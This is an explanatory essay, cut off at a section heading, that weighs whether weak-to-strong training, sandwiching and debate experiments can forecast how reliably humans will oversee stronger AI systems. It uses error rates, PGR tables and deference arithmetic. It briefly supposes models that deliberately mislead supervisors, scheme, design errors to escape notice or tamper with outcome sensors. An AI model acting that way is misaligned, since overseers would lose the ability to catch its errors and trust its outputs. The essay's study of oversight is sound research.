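# Weak-to-strong, sandwiching and debate results as predictors of future AI oversight

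## What is being forecast and what the experiments measure

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces and correcting the system when it goes wrong. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and coding tools, build this checking into training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those rated highly. RLHF therefore depends on whether the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. Scalable oversight methods aim to keep supervision reliable when the system knows more, or can do more, than its supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) includes the case in which the model deliberately misleads its supervisors.

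Methods for overseeing AI on tasks no human can do are difficult to test directly, because the experimenter usually cannot mark the answers either. Researchers therefore run three kinds of stand-in experiment. They train a strong model on a weaker model's labels (weak-to-strong), ask non-experts to work with a model that knows more than they do (sandwiching), or have judges decide debates between capable models (debate). Whether the results predict anything about future oversight depends on what one wants to predict.

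### Why checking gets harder

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks at increasing levels of difficulty. At the first level, a person can do the task and show the machine how. At the second, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success, as when a simulated robot does a backflip. The paper compares these two levels to the complexity classes P and NP, roughly the problems a computer can solve quickly and the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. At higher levels, the person cannot judge even an answer that comes with an explanation, because its flaw is too subtle. A second system could point out the flaw, but that criticism may have a flaw of its own, and so on.

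A person who cannot do a task may still be able to check it. Irving and colleagues give an example from the board game Go. If AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, proposes a move, only a player of about its own strength can judge whether the move is good. But if two copies of the program play the game out, a novice can count the final score, which is linked to the proposed move by a long chain of moves.

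Many outputs have no such final score. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Its users cannot tell by reading the code whether it does what they intended, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. Raters in that position still give ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) points out that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF rewards the model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is.

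### The forecast target

Oversight reliability is how often an overseer, using a given procedure, accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones from a stronger system. Forecasting it means predicting two error rates: the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs the overseer accepts, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of right outputs the overseer rejects. A usable forecast gives both rates for a specific date, class of tasks, type of overseer and procedure, including the time allowed per item. For example, one forecast might be that in December 2029, professional mathematicians with one day per item and a debate transcript from two AI systems will accept fewer than 10% of the wrong proofs and reject fewer than 4% of the right ones, on research problems that no human has solved.

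A single accuracy figure is not enough to measure oversight. If a system produces 1,000 outputs and 950 are right, an overseer who accepts them all gives the correct verdict 95% of the time but catches none of the wrong outputs. An overseer who exactly meets the forecast's limits accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 4% of right ones. From the same batch, she accepts 912 right outputs and 5 wrong ones, so about one accepted output in 180 is wrong. If half the batch were wrong, the same error rates would let through 480 right outputs and 50 wrong ones, and more than 9% of the accepted outputs would be wrong. The share of errors that reaches a user therefore depends on how often the system errs as well as on the overseer's error rates.

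The two rates trade off against each other. Michael and colleagues ask their judges for a probability and score it with a rule under which honest probabilities do best on average. Someone running an oversight procedure on such probabilities can choose how sure the judge must be before an output passes. A stricter threshold lets fewer wrong outputs through but rejects more right ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also accounts for human error. It builds its guarantees on two bounds for each round of checking, one on how often a check passes a false claim and one on how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. A forecast of oversight reliability has to include both, since even a sound check can pass bad work if the human makes a mistake in carrying it out.

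Eliciting a capability means getting a model to use the knowledge and ability it already has on the task at hand. Burns and colleagues argue that a weak supervisor only needs to elicit what a strong model already knows, without teaching it anything new. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether the code follows its instructions. Similarly, Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a little further training on good examples, makes it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable in this sense but does badly when simply asked.

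Weak supervision could elicit everything a model knows and still leave people unable to tell its remaining errors from its successes. A careful overseer might also catch every mistake of a model that is delivering only half of what it could. Burns and colleagues hope that good elicitation will help with catching errors too, by yielding superhuman reward models or safety classifiers that do the checking. A forecaster who relies on this route also has to forecast the checker's error rates.

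### How anyone could score such a forecast

A forecast is of little use if nobody can check whether it was right, and checking takes some ingenuity when the tasks are beyond all humans. There are four ways to do it, and each works for only some tasks.

Some answers can be checked by waiting for the outcome. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discusses this in an appendix to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), the essay that introduced sandwiching. Her example is a model that picks stocks better than any analyst. Researchers could compare a model trained on the judgments of assisted analysts with one trained on what prices did over a year. Oversight could be scored in a similar way, by recording the overseer's verdicts now and marking them once the outcome is known. Cotra does not think outcomes can be trusted indefinitely, because a strongly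 superhuman system might tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure them. Questions that resolve within a year or two may also be easier for an overseer to check than questions that never do.

Formal proof allows an overseer's verdict to be checked without waiting. If a system writes its argument in a formal language, a small program can verify every step, and researchers can compare the overseer's verdict on the informal version with the result. This works for mathematics and some properties of software. The check covers only the statement as written, so a person still has to judge whether that statement captures the intended question.

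Most current experiments are in effect expert audits, in which better-qualified people review the overseer's verdicts afterwards. Such audits are impossible by definition once no human is better qualified than the overseer. Cotra suggests giving ordinary people and top experts the same AI assistance and seeing whether models trained on each group's feedback behave alike. Similar behavior would be encouraging, though both groups could make the same mistakes.

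The remaining method is to plant errors. An experimenter alters a correct output in a known way and checks whether the overseer notices. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes one logic task whose wrong answers were made by altering correct ones. Planting errors gives an exact count of the wrong items, which is needed to calculate a false acceptance rate. But someone has to think of each planted error. The mistakes a stronger system makes by itself, or designs to escape notice, may be harder to spot, so a rate based only on planted errors probably understates how often the overseer would accept wrong outputs.

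### Performance gap recovered

In a weak-to-strong experiment a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. Burns and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Train a small model on true answers. Its test score is the weak score. Have it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels, and score it against the true answers.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true answers. Its score is the ceiling, which stands for "everything the strong model knows" about the task.

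The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the other two. In the notation of Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, slightly shortened:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A student that only matches its supervisor has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 12 of the 20 points available, so PGR is 12/20 = 0.6.

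The same 0.6 is compatible with very different amounts of error, as some invented cases show.

| Weak score | Ceiling | Student at PGR 0.6 | Student's error rate | Error rate at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 66% | 34% | 30% |
| 60% | 80% | 72% | 28% | 20% |
| 60% | 99% | 83.4% | 16.6% | 1% |
| 90% | 99% | 95.4% | 4.6% | 1% |

With a ceiling of 70% (top row), the student makes errors only slightly more often than a copy trained on true answers. With a ceiling of 99% and the same weak supervisor, it makes errors almost seventeen times as often as such a copy, even though its absolute error rate is half that of the student in the top row. Somebody who predicts a PGR of 0.6 for a future system therefore also needs the weak score and the ceiling to predict its error rate. They cannot measure the ceiling on the tasks that matter most because, as Burns and colleagues note, nobody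 will have true answers for tasks that humans cannot evaluate.

PGR measures elicitation. Nobody in the experiment accepts or rejects the student's outputs, and the researchers use the true answers only for scoring. PGR is indirectly relevant to oversight reliability because the hope is that a student trained this way will serve as the checker.

### Sandwiching

In her essay, Cotra considers a model that seems to know more about a subject than its users do, such as GPT-3, an early large language model, giving health advice. She asks how the users could get the model's best advice and how they would know they had. She proposes "sandwiching" the model between two groups of humans, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable, and looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. For example, people who cannot code might try to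 train a coding model as well as software engineers could, or people who speak only English might try to train a translation model.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental programme that depends on denying the non-experts any expert help, including anything experts have already written. The non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts then judge whether that confidence was justified, and the researchers revise the method and try again. They ultimately want a technique that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt without the experts' verdict, because no expert will be able to give one on a system that surpasses all humans.

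Bowman and colleagues also allow participants to talk to a fixed model instead of retraining it, and allow an existing answer key to replace the experts. An experiment that takes both shortcuts measures how accurately a person with an AI assistant answers questions. This is closer to oversight reliability than PGR is, because a human is weighing a stronger system's advice. However, the figure is usually an overall accuracy, which has to be split by whether the model's advice was right to get the two error rates.

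### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this holds.

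Irving and colleagues use a counting problem to illustrate how a weak judge might settle a dispute between stronger debaters. Alice claims to know the exact number of primes below some enormous number. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and Bob again picks the false part. A range of 2<sup>n</sup> numbers shrinks to a single number after n rounds, and the judge then only has to check some sums and test whether that number is prime. With perfect play, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, but human judges make mistakes and many disputes do not divide so neatly.

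Researchers test whether the opposing debater contributes anything by removing it. In consultancy, as Michael and colleagues define it, the judge questions a single expert who argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. They intend it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a rater cannot tell when an unreliable expert is misleading them. The even split also means that a judge gains nothing by always believing the consultant, since that strategy scores 50%. In a simpler baseline, which Kenton and colleagues also use, the judge answers alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) explains that this baseline guards against crediting the debate with answers the judge already knew.

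It would make little sense to consult an expert on those terms, and Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued for a tougher comparison in which the model chooses which answer to defend and training rewards it for being convincing. Roger argued that if the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for the falsehood, even a scheming model does best by defending the truth. A commenter with a background in scalable oversight disputed the premise, arguing that a non-expert who hears only one side may find a proof that √3 is rational as plausible as a proof that it is irrational, and needs to hear the two sides argue against each other to spot the bad proof. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) nevertheless treats open consultancy as the cleaner baseline, because forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially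 weak.

The choice of baseline changes what an accuracy figure means. If a judge believes the consultant 90% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, she scores 75% under assigned consultancy, where the consultant argues for the right answer half the time. Under open consultancy, with a model that picks the right answer 90% of the time, she scores 87%. She would score 90% by always deferring to the model, but she would then catch none of its errors instead of 60% of them. A reply beneath Roger's post defends the even split by noting that deferring to a 90%-accurate model yields 90% accuracy without any supervision. For a forecast, the judge's accuracy when the model is wrong matters more than either overall score, and researchers can provide it by reporting the right and wrong cases separately.

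In a debate between two fixed answers, one of them correct, accepting a falsehood and rejecting the truth are not separate errors, because a judge who picks the wrong answer does both. The judge also knows that one of the two answers is right, whereas an overseer checking a single proof or program can't assume that it is correct.

### What a leading indicator has to do

A leading indicator is a present measurement that helps predict a later outcome. Economists watch building permits, for example, because builders usually get them months before a house exists. PGR, sandwiching scores or debate accuracy can be leading indicators of oversight reliability only if three conditions hold.

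The indicator must be measurable early. All of these measures are, because researchers choose tasks with known answers. For the same reason, none of the tasks is the kind the forecast is about, which are tasks without known answers.

A useful predictor must also vary with the target, which is whether future oversight will be reliable. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of a result if oversight will be reliable by its probability if oversight will not be. If a good debate score has a 90% chance of occurring when oversight will be reliable and an 80% chance when it will not, the ratio is 1.125 and the score should barely change anyone's forecast. Judge accuracy is more closely tied to the target than performance gap recovered (PGR) is, because it at least involves someone accepting or rejecting a stronger system's claims, whereas PGR can rise with no change in what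 people can check.

Finally, the indicator must keep the same relation to the target as systems change. That requires a common scale for the capability gap between overseer and system. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes such a scale, giving each party a single capability number that determines its accuracy when it answers alone. Experimenters create the gap in different ways, by hiding a text from the judge or by choosing a smaller model as judge, and these gaps may not fall on the same scale as the gap between a person and a superhuman system. The relation may also change for other reasons, for instance if people make different kinds of mistakes from weak models.

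Cotra gives the most explicit reason for expecting these results to carry over to more capable models. If similar tools help non-experts across several domains and at several levels of ability, and nobody has built the experts' knowledge into the tools, she sees no particular reason why they should stop working as models go from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. She calls this a starting assumption and says she is very unsure what the work would look like past that point. Her argument also covers only a small increase in capability, while many forecasts of oversight concern much more capable systems.

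## Experiments in which a weak model trains a stronger one

Weak-to-strong experiments can test much larger capability gaps than the small step Cotra had in mind, because researchers can choose a supervising model as weak as they like. Burns and colleagues introduced the design at OpenAI in 2023, using models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Developers have long since replaced those models, but later work still builds on their results.

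### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues ran their procedure on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, common sense, inference and sentiment, which they turned into yes/no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model is given a position and has to produce the best first move. The third was reward modelling, in which the model is given candidate replies in a ChatGPT conversation and predicts which one human raters preferred. RLHF uses such a reward model to score outputs in place of a person.

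In the simplest version, called naive, the student learns only to predict the weak labels. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, though by very different amounts. PGR is given here as a percentage.

| Task | PGR with naive training | With a stronger supervisor | With a stronger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | Rises |
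| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when the gap is small | Rises | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%; almost never above 20% | Stays low | Stays low |

On the language benchmarks, PGR fell when the supervisor got weaker but rose when the student got stronger, although both changes widen the capability gap. The second case matters most for forecasting, because human overseers will stay roughly as able as they are now while AI systems improve. But as the student got stronger, PGR fell on chess and stayed low on reward modelling. The experiments don't show which of these three patterns a new field, such as research mathematics, would follow.

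The chess result is the most worrying of these trends. With the weakest supervisors, accuracy stayed flat as the students grew, even though the larger students could have played much better chess.

Reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to oversight, since a reward model is used to accept or reject replies. Burns and colleagues plot accuracies between about 60% and 72% for this task, so recovering a tenth of the gap means gaining about one percentage point at most. The "true answers" are human raters' preferences, and the raters may have been wrong about which reply was better.

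The researchers checked their methods against true answers while developing them, though they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. People supervising a system on tasks beyond human ability could not tune a method against true answers.

### Attempts to recover more

A student that fits its labels too closely learns the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw students begin to do this before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping training at the best moment improved results noticeably, but the researchers needed the true answers to find that moment. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which implies shared errors. For example, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, both must be wrong on at least 10% of the items.

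Their main remedy was an extra training term, the auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when the weak labels disagree. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, writes the simplest form as

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here $f$ is the student's predicted probability, $f_w$ is the weak label, and $\hat f$ is the student's current prediction rounded to yes or no. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student puts less probability on the label. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own rounded prediction counts in training.

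With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than naive training, and on some datasets it helped little or did harm. The term adds no information about the task. It relies on the student's confident answers being mostly right, and it will entrench them if they are wrong.

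The method also needs a sensible cut-off between yes and no. EleutherAI used the median of the student's last 32 predictions, so that about half count as yes. That suits datasets with equal numbers of each answer. Someone checking real outputs does not know what share of them is wrong, and the method could push the student to answer yes too often or too rarely.

Other remedies worked only on some tasks. In bootstrapping, the weak model trains a slightly larger one, which then labels data for an even larger one. With two intermediate models, chess accuracy kept improving where it had previously flattened out. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language benchmarks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, without the human ratings. This raised PGR by about 10–20%, even when the ceiling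 model had the same extra training.

EleutherAI then tried to improve on these methods with much smaller open models. A Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The team used 25 datasets and excluded four on which every model was already almost perfect. The student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models or on very large ones.

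The improvements mostly failed. The team tried:

- having the trained student relabel the data and training a fresh copy on the new labels, twice over;
- replacing the confidence term with a penalty on uncertainty, or training only on examples the student was unsure about;
- fitting simple classifiers, called probes, to the strong model's internal activations, and using their predictions directly or as new labels;
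- dropping the examples on which a probe disagreed most strongly with the weak labels.

None of these methods consistently beat ordinary training, and some of the probe methods did very badly on particular datasets. The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but EleutherAI's two significance tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is weak evidence of a typical benefit. This does not contradict the jump to nearly 80%, because EleutherAI estimates that its pair of models falls in a size range where the original plots also show little effect.

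EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, a PGR below 100% does not mean that training failed to elicit some of that knowledge. The ceiling model may also have learned something new from its true labels, and PGR cannot separate new learning from knowledge the model already had.

Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence that weak labels bring out existing knowledge. They trained probes on true answers to measure how easily the right answer could be read from a model's activations. Fine-tuning the strong model on weak labels, which included mistakes, raised the probe's score from 72% to 78%, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on true answers.

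### The capability gap in later work

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) studies the gap in models that write whole responses instead of choosing between two answers. Its method compares a weak model before and after training on preferences and generates text from the words that training made more likely. The strong model learns from that text, then to prefer it to its own earlier responses. With weak models of 3 billion parameters, the method raised the average score on two instruction-following benchmarks from 35.2 to 52.7 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 26.5 to 41.6 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

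The gains were larger when the two models were closer in size. A 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a supervisor of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion. That fits the chess and language results, but when the student is held fixed, a supervisor closer to it in size is also a better one, so the effect of the gap can't be separated from the effect of supervision quality. Larger students also gained more. A 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion supervisor improved more than a 3-billion student with a 1.5-billion supervisor, though the supervisor changed along with the student. These gains are in benchmark win rate over the untrained student. Without a ceiling model, PGR can't be calculated for comparison with the earlier figures.

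The baselines in the same experiment may matter more to a forecaster than the new method does. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 3-billion-parameter model's ordinary outputs cut the student's score from 35.2 to 23.4, while the supervisor scored 22.8. PGR would therefore be slightly positive for any ceiling above the supervisor's score, even though the student lost a third of its own score in training. The Llama student fell from 26.5 to 14.1, well below its supervisor's 21.8. Adding the confidence loss barely helped, with scores of 25.3 for Qwen and 16.0 for Llama.

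These students had already had instruction training, unlike the raw pretrained models used as students in 2023, so they had more existing ability to lose under weak supervision. Future systems will probably also have had a good deal of training before weak supervision begins. Forecasters should therefore check how well the strong model performed before the weak model trained it, which PGR does not include.

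The number of weak labels matters as well as the capability gap. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses an analysis of linear regression to argue that a moderate number of weak labels can work better than a very large one. It cites 2025 experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable. A curve of PGR against capability gap therefore holds only for the number of labels used to produce it.

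### When in pre-training the effect appears

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how much pre-training a student needs before it can beat its supervisor. They took 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open models whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. Models of about 1 billion parameters supervised each snapshot on two reward-modelling tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness.

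For roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots, the student essentially never beat its supervisor. Results then improved as pre-training went on, and finally levelled off and fluctuated. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, but the improvement they describe was progressive, so their result is not evidence that the effect appears all at once.

They also analyze a simplified mathematical model, in which a student that starts from random settings learns nothing useful, even from true labels. Pre-training starts the student close enough to the right answer for training to move it closer, until the supervisor's errors prevent further progress. The bound on the remaining error includes the term $2\phi^2/\mu^2$, where $\phi$ limits how far the weak labels push training in the wrong direction and $\mu$ measures how strongly the truth pulls it back. Doubling $\phi$ quadruples this term.

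How accurately a linear probe reads the target concept from a snapshot may be a leading indicator of how well weak supervision will later work. It predicted that outcome better than pre-training loss, the usual guide, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness task. But the students in this experiment were linear classifiers on top of a frozen model, which makes them probes trained on weak labels, so the correlation is not surprising. Measuring probe accuracy also requires true answers, so the indicator can't be used for the tasks we want to forecast, where those answers are missing.

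If the effect does depend on pre-training in this way, a single model could be ready for weak supervision on one subject but not on another that it has barely learned. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) makes a similar assumption, that pre-training has already given the strong model a rough location for the relevant concept and the weak labels only have to point it out. The paper proves that the student then learns the task from relatively few examples and keeps its other abilities. However, the guarantee for the student's accuracy is limited by the weak model's errors, and the paper tests it only on synthetic data. The theorem explains how a few weak labels could bring out knowledge the student already has, but not how the student could outperform its supervisor.

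### Predicting the gain without true answers

Because PGR depends on true answers, a forecaster would much rather have something measurable on tasks where none exist. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a candidate in the disagreement between the trained student and its supervisor, which they call misfit. Their theorem is

$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le d(\text{weak}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{weak})$$

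where $d$ is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. The last term is the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 1.0 and the misfit is 0.3, the student's error is at most 0.7. The student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it.

The theorem has four conditions:

1. The task is to predict a number, and squared difference measures the error.
2. The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only the model's last linear layer.
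3. One of those functions is exactly right.
4. Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the weak labels.

The proof is geometric. The supervisor is a point outside the set, the student is the nearest point inside it, and the truth is also inside. Since the set is convex, the straight line from the student to the truth stays inside it, so a small step along that line cannot bring the student closer to the supervisor. The angle at the student, between the directions to the supervisor and to the truth, is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth, which rearranges into the inequality above.

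Misfit is easy to measure, even on a task no human can do. Because an error cannot be negative, the theorem also implies that the supervisor's error is at least as large as the misfit. But misfit alone gives no estimate of the student's remaining error. With a misfit of 0.3, the bound on the student's error is 0.05 if the supervisor's error is 0.35 and 1.7 if it is 2.0. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the supervisor with the smallest difference between error and misfit, but this also requires knowing each supervisor's true error.

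The theorem did well on synthetic data, where gain and misfit were nearly equal. The match was looser on real molecular-property data. On the Lipop dataset, all eight supervisors produced students whose error exceeded the simple formula's limit, for example 1.07 against 0.90. On the ESOL dataset, several of the limits were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Charikar and colleagues prove a looser version with extra terms for a student that cannot represent the truth exactly and has finitely many examples. They take the negative values as a sign that these terms are not small in practice.

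Misfit can also measure harm, which is a more serious problem for a forecaster. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles so that the model with the better internal representation supervised the other, misfit matched the amount by which the student got worse. The same happened without a swap when both models had too little pre-training data, because the larger network then learned worse representations than the smaller one. Someone who measures a misfit of 0.3 and has no true answers cannot tell whether the student improved or got worse by 0.3, unless they already know that the student represents the task better than the supervisor does.

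The original theorem does not cover classification, which includes any task where an overseer accepts or rejects. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification, but only for an unusual form of training. The student must minimise the usual measure of disagreement with the measure's two arguments reversed, and its output must be a weighted average of many classifiers, for instance 100. The guarantee therefore does not cover the standard training in the 2023 experiments. It also concerns cross-entropy, so it does not directly show how many more answers the student gets right.

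For yes/no questions, a simpler relation holds without any conditions. When the student and supervisor disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share $D$ of the items, and the student is right in a fraction $p$ of those cases, the student's accuracy exceeds the supervisor's by $D(2p-1)$. For example, if they disagree on 10% of items, the student can be at most 10 percentage points more or less accurate than the supervisor. Determining which is more accurate requires the true answers.

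### Whose mistakes the student learns from

In these experiments, the small model mislabels examples because its ability is limited, not because anyone has arranged its errors to mislead the student. The kind of error still makes a large difference. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows, for a simple type of regression, that when most of the teacher's error is variance (error that would change with a different training sample), a suitably chosen student can always improve faster with more data than the teacher does. Systematic errors are harder for the student to avoid because they form a pattern it can learn.

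Human errors may be easier for the student to predict than a small model's errors. Language models learn from so much human writing that they are likely to become very good at predicting what people will say. A student that can already predict human judgments could reproduce them, mistakes included, instead of giving its own better answer. Burns and colleagues raise this problem. Their students had no comparable practice at imitating small language models, and the larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than the smaller ones did. That trend might reverse with human supervisors, so the published PGRs may well be higher than human supervision would achieve.

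Weak-to-strong results are good evidence that a capable model can do better than the flawed labels it learns from, at least on familiar yes/no tasks with another model as supervisor. They are much weaker evidence about how reliable oversight is, because the procedure gives users no way to identify which of the stronger model's answers are wrong. EleutherAI similarly concludes that even when a model generalises as intended, someone has to verify that it has, using a signal more reliable than unaided human supervision.

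Burns and colleagues suggest having people label examples in fields outside their expertise, which would test whether student models copy human mistakes. The experiment would still leave out the person who has to decide whether to accept the student's output.

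## Experiments in which non-experts oversee a model with its help

Unlike weak-to-strong experiments, sandwiching experiments include a person who has to decide whether to accept the stronger model's answers. They can still make oversight look more reliable than it is, because a person can also score well by trusting a good model.

### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2022, using a dialogue assistant with 52 billion parameters and two sets of four-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of school, university and professional exam practice questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY's questions are about short stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

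Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, so the researchers excluded one person from each group who scored too high alone (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY). The table gives the results for the other four in each group.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
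| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people using the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model's best score alone. On MMLU, participants found it useful to ask for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question after clearing the conversation. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked for them in the story.

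Working with the model also made people more confident, and on MMLU their confidence did not predict their errors well. The four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. These questions accounted for about 16 of the vote's 22 errors.

Bowman and colleagues did not think their results justified using plain conversation to oversee more capable systems. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the model had probably trained on similar ones, while scalable oversight matters most on tasks unlike those a model was trained on.

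### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts of these conversations. On MMLU, participants averaged 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people on MMLU may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This strategy would not have helped much on QuALITY, because nobody had time to read the story.

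The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation. People probably ask more about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong whatever strategy they use. But some simple arithmetic shows how much the strategy could achieve. If people know the answers to a share $k$ of the questions, and the model is right with probability $m$ on the rest, the pair scores

$$k + (1-k)m$$

With $k = 0.4$ and $m = 0.7$, the pair scores 82%. That beats both the people, who know 40% of the answers, and the model, which gets 70%, even though nobody has checked any of the model's answers. If the model is equally accurate on the questions people know and the ones they don't, the pair's gain over the model alone is $k(1-m)$, or 12 percentage points here. With a better model and harder questions, such as $k = 0.05$ and $m = 0.95$, the gain falls to 0.25 percentage points.

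The share of errors that people catch falls as well. Someone who defers to the model whenever she doesn't know the answer catches its errors only on questions she does know, so under the same assumption she catches a share $k$ of them. Between the two examples, the pair's accuracy rises from 82% to 95% while the false acceptance rate rises from 60% to 95%. A forecaster who extrapolated from accuracy would conclude that oversight was improving, even though the person catches only 5% of the model's errors in the second example.

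This arithmetic closely fits the 2022 result on MMLU. Someone who knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score 57.2% if $k$ were about 0.43. If they deferred to the model instead of guessing, and the model was right 57.2% of the time, they would score 75.6%. The participants averaged 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the prediction rises to 80% if we use the model's accuracy with its best prompt. But participants could have reached their score without any skill at checking the model's answers.

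Combining four people's answers on MMLU raised accuracy by almost nine points when they worked alone and by less than three when they worked with the model. The smaller gain is also what one would expect if they all deferred to the same model and so made the same mistakes. On QuALITY, where people could check quotations against the text, voting still raised accuracy by about nine points when they worked with the model.

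The formula for the gain assumes that what people know is independent of what the model gets wrong. In practice, questions that are easy for people are often easy for models too. If the model were right on 90% of the questions people know, the 12-point gain in the first example would shrink to 4. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), committees of three people answered 3,957 questions about safety-relevant tasks. The committees were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 34.7%. If the two were independent, people would have been right where Sonnet was wrong on about 22% of the questions, but they were on only 12.7%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41. Real gains from deference are therefore likely to be smaller than the formula implies.

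### Two attempts to do better than deference

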